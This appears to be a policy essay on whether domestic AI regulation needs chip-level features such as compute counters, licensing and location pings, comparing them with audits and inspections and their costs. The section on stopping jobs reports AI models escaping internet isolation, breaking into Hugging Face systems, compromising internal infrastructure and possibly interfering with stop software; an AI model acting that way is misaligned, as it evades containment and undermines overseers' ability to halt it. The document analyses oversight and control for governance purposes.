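A government that regulates companies on its own territory doesn't need another state's consent. It can demand records, send inspectors into a building and prosecute managers who lie. Sceptics therefore doubt that domestic rules need special chips. Their argument has three premises:

1. A government can compel records, enter sites and punish firms on its own soil.
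2. The largest AI developers are few, and regulators know who they are.
3. Operators can already measure and stop the work on their chips with ordinary software.

If all three are true, a regulator would learn little from a chip feature that it could not learn by using its existing powers.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the know-your-customer scheme discussed earlier, suggests starting with a threat, working out what assurance would meet it, and only then picking a mechanism. In his view, hardware adds resistance to tampering and the ability to enforce a rule from the moment of purchase. Both matter a great deal for a chip that may end up with a smuggler, but less for one in a building that inspectors can visit next week.

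### What current laws check

When a model reaches the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission and document the compute it used. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but it does not meter anyone's chips.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. Developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. The UK relies on voluntary tests of new models by its AI Security Institute.

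Congress had not passed a federal counterpart when OpenAI asked it in 2026 for mandatory national safety rules. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, had required cloud providers to report very large clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second with fast networking, or about 100,000 H100s. Ansari concludes that such reporting is administratively workable, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat.

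The laws now in force rely on the developer's own compute figure, which can determine which duties apply. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European and Californian laws. Unlike the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, it depends on those laws' compute thresholds.

The first dispute under California's law concerned a company's safeguards, and no count of operations could settle it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes this. The possible penalty was in the millions of dollars, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed. The power to punish is therefore weaker than it sounds if the legislature sets the fines too low.

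### What a chip meter would add to a threshold

Suppose a regulator is worried that a developer will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without reporting it. The regulator then wants assurance that no single model was trained with more than that amount. An on-chip counter seems the obvious mechanism, and Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data traffic.

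A large developer routinely performs more than 10^26 operations across all its work. The 550,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had at the end of 2025 would reach that total about every five days at 40 per cent of peak. Much of that work would be serving customers or running experiments. To compare a single model with a threshold of 10^26 operations, someone has to decide which jobs contributed to it, including failed runs, later fine-tuning and perhaps the compute that another model used to write training data. An auditor with access to the job records can do this accounting better than a mechanism on the chip can.

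A counter could still show that the job records are complete, because the recorded jobs should add up to its total. The existing counters are enough for this if the operator is honest, but they were never secure, because they were designed for debugging and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari would use these counters for near-term domestic regulation with cooperative providers and keep the enclosed guarantee processor for cases that need more assurance.

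Regulators may also stop using compute as their measure. OpenAI has asked Congress for rules based on capabilities. Its chief scientist has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the same data for Anthropic but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. An auditor can measure loss by running the model on a test text, and counting operations would not help.

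### How long the developers stay few

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview, Heim estimated that probably fewer than 30 actors trained models at large scale and suggested enforcing rules through their cloud providers. A regulator could assign a team of auditors to each of 30 companies.

The number of companies a regulator would have to oversee depends on the compute threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s. For 10^25 it needs 2,900, at a rental cost of about $14 million, and for 10^24 it needs 290, at about $1.4 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

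There is now some pressure to lower the thresholds. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, which would put them below California's threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. If they did, Anthropic would remain a covered company, but duties tied to a particular model would miss many of its products.

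European regulators face the same choice. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but by Kaplan's figures it would exempt most of this year's Claude models from the Act's systemic-risk duties.

A much lower threshold would favour automatic reporting, since no agency could audit thousands of developers closely. It would not necessarily favour chip features, because most small developers rent their chips from providers that already record chip-hours for billing. The case for signed reports from chips applies only to small developers that own their hardware, and even for them an agency could start with ordinary software and audit a random sample of firms.

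### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's recent history shows what an operator can do without special chips and why it felt the need to act. In July 2026, during a security test, its models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, an agent in training found another way out and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

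In that second escape, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, a Japanese news report). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches.

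In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. One of them is a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works in the software layer that runs the models, so it can stop a job even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the servers briefly store the result of each permission check. Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

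This is much like offline licensing with a 35-second licence, because in both systems the work continues only while someone keeps permitting it. Here, however, OpenAI issues the permission and can rewrite the software.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop. In the September case, up to 18 minutes would still have passed before anyone looked at the alert. Control Room covers inference, including the answers a model generates while it learns by trial and error, but pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't produce such output.

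OpenAI has paused training without relying on hardware mechanisms. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had interrupted some of its work. 日本時事新聞 reports a two-week halt to one form of training and a delay to the company's largest planned run. After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

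A willing operator can stop its chips quickly, and a legislature could require it to do so when a regulator orders it. At present, OpenAI decides for itself whether to stop. Its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at a certain level of risk, but it also judges whether a model has reached that level. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is a voluntary commitment, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

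If an operator ignored an order, a government could turn to the operator's suppliers. OpenAI rents almost all its compute, so its cloud provider could cut it off, and a company with its own data center still depends on a power supply. Licensed chips would be more precise, since they could stop one job without cutting power to a whole hall. They might also help if a model learned to interfere with the software that stops it. That has been less far-fetched since July, when the models compromised part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. But a model also couldn't interfere with a circuit breaker that only a person can operate, and circuit breakers are available now.

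### Developers that deceive their regulator

Software records are reliable only if the company that keeps them is honest. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log all its GPU-hours, with details such as the type of work, the model and the user, and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent when a company slows its research. They argue that companies would have strong reasons to cheat, so the basic log is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

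An error of 6 per cent is small enough to confirm a broad shift in how companies use their chips, but too large to rule out one secret training run. Six per cent of xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents is 33,000, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months at 40 per cent of peak performance.

A domestic regulator can narrow that gap in ways a foreign one cannot. It can question engineers under oath, protect whistleblowers, compare the log with electricity bills, and fit the power sensors and network taps described earlier. Signed records from the chips would be a useful supplement because they would make the log harder to alter afterwards. They would be less useful for checking Google, which designs the chips it trains on and so would also have designed the mechanism that signs the records.

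On balance, the risk of deception is a reason for better audits by people the developer can't dismiss. Making hardware resistant to physical attack adds little when an inspector can open the server.

### Secrets and regulators without territory

Developers may also object to domestic auditors because of trade secrets. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that hardware could let developers prove claims, such as that a model had passed certain safety evaluations, without exposing sensitive information.

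Within one country, the law can deal with much of this. Bank supervisors read confidential accounts, and a government can prosecute an inspector who leaks. Some developers already accept a good deal of scrutiny. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates its compute and says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. A statutory audit, however, would not depend on a voluntary invitation that Anthropic can withdraw.

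Secrecy is a better argument for chip features when the regulator has no authority over the site, which is more common than the phrase "domestic regulation" suggests. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, but American companies train most of the leading ones, largely on chips in the United States. The Commission can fine xAI, but neither it nor California can send inspectors to the company's data centers near Memphis.

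These regulators could require a report from an accredited auditor before a company could sell in their market. But a developer, or the American government, might refuse to let an auditor working for a foreign authority handle a model's weights. A signed statement from the chips that revealed only the agreed facts might then be the only evidence both sides would accept. This is a reason to build in reporting features such as attestation, but not restrictions, because the threat of losing the market is enough to make a company obey once the facts are known.

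### Proof for other governments

If the United States and China agreed to cap training, each would probably enforce the cap through its own domestic law, and each would suspect the other of going easy on its own developers. One government's power to compel records and enter sites would not reassure the other, because the government under suspicion would be the one using that power.

O'Gara and colleagues expect that being able to enforce chip licences would make countries more confident that others are complying and more willing to cooperate on safety standards. They would use licensing only if future risks warrant it, or with less trusted actors. Outside devices and foreign inspectors could also prove compliance, but chip features have the advantage when a government would accept a signed report and refuse a foreign inspector.

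This reason to want verifiable chips applies only to a treaty, since a country that only wanted to enforce its own cap would not need to convince anyone abroad. But chips stay in use for years, so those bought under domestic rules could still be running when a treaty takes effect. Heim's point about enforcement from purchase onward applies here, because a government that waits for a treaty before it asks for secure counters will have data centers full of chips without them.

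### When the sceptic is right

Domestic regulation does not need new chip features when it covers only a few dozen developers, the regulator has the right to enter their sites, and only the home government has to trust the results. It does need auditors who have full access to job records and whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss. Under those conditions, money would be better spent on auditors than on chip features.

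The United States could meet these conditions at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it has not created the auditors. OpenAI supports two California bills that would help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The case against needing hardware mechanisms is already weaker for the European Union, because so many of the chips are on another continent. If training a dangerous model came to need only 10^24 FLOP, auditors could no longer visit everyone able to train one, and a regulator would need automatic reports from the developers that own their chips. The regulator would have to ask for secure reporting some years earlier, while those chips were still being designed.

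## What chip features add to the other mechanisms, and at what cost

An agency deciding whether to fund auditors or chip features needs to compare their marginal value, meaning the violations each would catch or deter that the other mechanisms would miss. A mechanism's marginal value can be far smaller than the number of violations it detects. If pings flagged 100 smuggled servers but investigators were already pursuing 90 of them, the pings' marginal value would be the other ten, plus any later shipments that the earlier warning prevented.

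### How much is left to catch

Existing methods expose a good deal of smuggling. In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's study of chip tracking, said that indictments and journalists had revealed more than ten schemes. Without any signal from the chips, C4ADS mapped purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

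Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its estimate of the total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. About 55 per cent would have gone unnoticed at the median and about 81 per cent at the top of the range, but almost none at the bottom. A new mechanism might therefore add a great deal or very little.

Pings could not reach every chip obtained by evading export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A company that designs its own chips to evade export controls won't include a feature that reports on them, so only checks at the factory could have caught that order.

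The marginal value of a chip feature also changes when other mechanisms change. Dille (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds was part of a package announced in the week its chief executive was due to testify to Congress. If Nvidia carries out the requirement, a law requiring pings would add only coverage of chips outside that programme and the assurance that Nvidia could not drop it later.

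### Substitutes and complements

Two mechanisms are substitutes if having one makes the other less worth adding, as with two cameras on the same gate. They are complements if having one makes the other more worth adding. Pings and a chip registry are complements because a ping may show that a chip is within 200 km of Singapore, but someone needs the registry to know that it should be in Dubai. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. These notices would supply much of the registry's data.

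Inspections and pings also depend on each other. There are too few inspectors to visit every site, so they need pings to show them where to look. When a chip stops responding, only a visit or a mail-in check can show whether its owner has sold it or just unplugged it. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore ping chips continuously, follow up anomalies by video, and send inspectors to the riskiest sites.

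Mechanisms that depend on each other can also fail together. If a shell company's chips never enter the registry, no server will check for replies from them, and inspectors won't have their serial numbers.

### An invented example: 50 sites and ten visits

In an example with invented numbers, American chips are at 50 foreign sites, and two of those sites have secretly sold some of their chips. Inspectors can make ten visits a year, and a visit always reveals missing chips.

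If inspectors choose ten sites at random, the chance that they miss both sites in violation is (40/50) × (39/49), or about 64 per cent. They have a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one, and on average they find 0.4 a year.

Now suppose that pings flag the two guilty sites and six honest ones with network trouble. Inspectors visit all eight and find both guilty sites, with two visits to spare. With the pings, they find 1.6 more guilty sites a year than they would without them.

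The value of pings depends on how many visits inspectors can make. With only two visits, pings would raise the average number of guilty sites visited from 0.08 to 0.5, a gain of 0.42. The gain peaks at about 1.7 with eight visits. It falls to 1 with 25 visits and to zero with 50, because inspectors would then visit every site anyway. In this example, pings and visits are complements until inspectors can visit every flagged site, and substitutes after that. BIS has so few officers abroad that pings and visits would probably still make each other more valuable.

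The number of false alarms matters just as much. The table assumes that inspectors visit flagged sites first, then use any remaining visits on other sites chosen at random.

| Result of the pings | Sites flagged | Chance of finding at least one guilty site | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pings | 0 | 36% | 4% |
| Both guilty sites and 6 honest ones flagged | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Both guilty sites and 12 honest ones flagged | 14 | 93% | 49% |
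| Both guilty sites and 24 honest ones flagged | 26 | 63% | 14% |
| All sites flagged | 50 | 36% | 4% |
| Guilty sites falsify their replies; 6 honest ones flagged | 6 | 18% | Under 1% |

If 1 per cent of honest owners' chips are offline at any time, a site with 1,000 chips will usually have about 10 that don't reply. A rule that flagged any missing reply would therefore flag almost every site that size. Flagging a site only when 3 per cent of its chips don't reply would avoid this, but an owner of 1,000 chips could then sell about 20 without being flagged.

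When the guilty sites falsify their replies, inspectors who trust the pings do worse than they would without them. They spend six visits on honest sites that were flagged and have only four left for the 44 that passed. Ignoring the flags would bring the chance of finding a guilty site back to 36 per cent, but the inspectors don't know that any replies were falsified. They see a few network faults and a long list of sites that passed, which an official might take as a reason to cut the inspection budget.

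Reserving visits for sites that passed is only a partial remedy, and better protection for the chips' keys would help more. If inspectors always spent five of their ten visits on such sites, the chance of finding at least one guilty site would rise from 18 to 22 per cent when the replies were false, but fall from 100 to 89 per cent when they were genuine.

### What pings cost

The lowest estimate comes from IAPS, which wrote in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer gives the same figure for the firmware update alone. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same IAPS study, also put firmware development at under $1 million, but they add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. At those prices, running the network for five years would cost about $13 million to $63 million. The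 $1 million estimate is now mostly outdated because it can't include a network of that size.

Part of the cost depends on who runs the servers. Nvidia could probably add location checks cheaply to the services it already runs. The independent operator that CSET recommends would cost more, because it would need its own servers and staff and BIS would have to certify it, but it would not have Nvidia's conflict of interest.

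Cost estimates also differ because of how the landmark servers are secured. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the travel times without touching a chip. A server in a guarded building costs more than one in a rented rack. Locating chips near a sensitive border also takes more landmarks.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that designs for location verification vary with the precision, power and performance each product needs. In one approach it describes, machines check that their neighbours are still there, so a thief would have to move the whole group. This shows that the machines are together but not where they are. It also would not have helped in the Super Micro case, where the smugglers allegedly sent servers on to China before anyone had installed them.

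Pings get cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows, because the same landmarks can serve many chips. At Avellar and Grunewald's prices, a network would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year if spread over the roughly 100,000 chips that Nvidia's software covers. For a million chips, it would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, as long as the network did not have to grow. Even $125 is about 0.25 per cent of the rough chip price of $50,000 used earlier.

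These figures exclude the work of following up on alarms, which grows with the number of sites and false alarms and could easily cost more than the servers.

### What visits, customer checks and new silicon cost

BIS's enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million in 2025, and the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks that fiscal year. Dividing the budget by the number of checks gives about $47,000 per check. This overstates the cost of an ordinary check, since the unit also runs criminal investigations, but opening and testing AI servers would take longer than an ordinary check. At $47,000 a visit, following up 250 alarms a year would cost about $12 million, nearly as much as the most expensive landmark network.

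By a rough estimate from the same figure, pings become cheaper than visits as the number of sites grows. Visiting each of the 50 sites in the example once a year would cost about $2.4 million, slightly less than the cheapest landmark network. Visiting 1,000 sites would cost $47 million, nearly four times as much as the most expensive network.

CSET's own comparison favours pings more strongly. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what pings and physical inspections would cost in each one and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, according to Tavenner's interview. The result therefore does not depend on a single set of assumptions, but anything the model leaves out is missing from every scenario.

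That comparison presents pings and inspections as alternative uses of the same budget and does not measure what they achieve together. The cheapest way to generate leads is of little use to an agency that can't follow them up, and Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources even with the $450 million the administration requested for 2027.

Like pings, mail-in checks have mostly fixed costs. In the CNAS estimate given earlier, 500 checks a year would cost about $22,000 each, while 5,000 would cost about $2,400 each. Avellar and Grunewald note that the offices receiving the chips would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. They suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They also suggest that BIS keep spare chips to lend to owners during a check. At $50,000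 each, 100 spares would tie up $5 million.

For cloud providers, the cost of compliance depends mostly on how many customers they have to check. Suppose investigating who owns a customer takes $10,000 of staff time. For a customer renting 1,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, that is less than 0.1 per cent of the $17.5 million it pays each year. The same check would wipe out the profit on a customer who spends $20,000. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that providers report large customers' total FLOP twice a year. They count this burden on companies as a cost, but weigh it by judgement without estimating a dollar amount.

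New silicon is the hardest item to price because the estimates for hardened chips discussed earlier are in years of development and chip area, not dollars. Extra hardware adds a cost to every chip, so its cost per chip doesn't fall as production grows the way a landmark network's does. If it added $100 to each chip, a million chips would cost $100 million more, eight times the highest estimate for a year of landmark servers. That might be reasonable for licensing or for records of what chips compute, where the owner has a strong reason to tamper, but firmware is the obvious place to start for location checks alone.

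### How good is the case for pings?

CSET expects location verification to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also sees overlooked shortcomings that limit the method's net value. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that location verification would deter "unknowable". A smuggler who expects to make $10,000 on a chip will still sell it if beating the location check costs $2,000, and smugglers' margins are rarely public. Others would switch to renting chips through a front company.

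Supporters of the Chip Security Act are more confident. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, calls location verification "proven technology" that companies can deploy at scale, with on-site audits for data centers not connected to the internet. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would become the main way of monitoring chips under the Act. GeoComply sells this technology, so it has an interest in that outcome.

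"Proven" fairly describes the measurement, which has worked on H100s, but it is too strong for the enforcement system, because BIS has not yet run one against smugglers who were trying to beat it. AI Frontiers makes the more modest and defensible claim that even an insecure system could give BIS an early signal and raise the risk of getting caught. The 50-site example supports this if smugglers would have to spend a lot to falsify replies, but an insecure system may be worse than none if they can do it cheaply.

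Hoefer, however, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025) that the proposal was "not currently a viable solution" and risked doing more harm than good. Later events have weakened his doubts about viability. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence that December, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). By Foster's account, the company has since accepted in private that it could meet the bill's requirements.

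The risk of harm is harder to dismiss, because none of these cost estimates includes sales lost to customers who don't want their chips to report their location to the US government. A single cancelled order for 10,000 chips would be worth about $500 million, several times the cost of running the most expensive landmark network for ten years. Nobody knows how many buyers would leave. That would depend partly on whether they could get comparable chips elsewhere, and partly on whether they believed the feature would never do more than report location.
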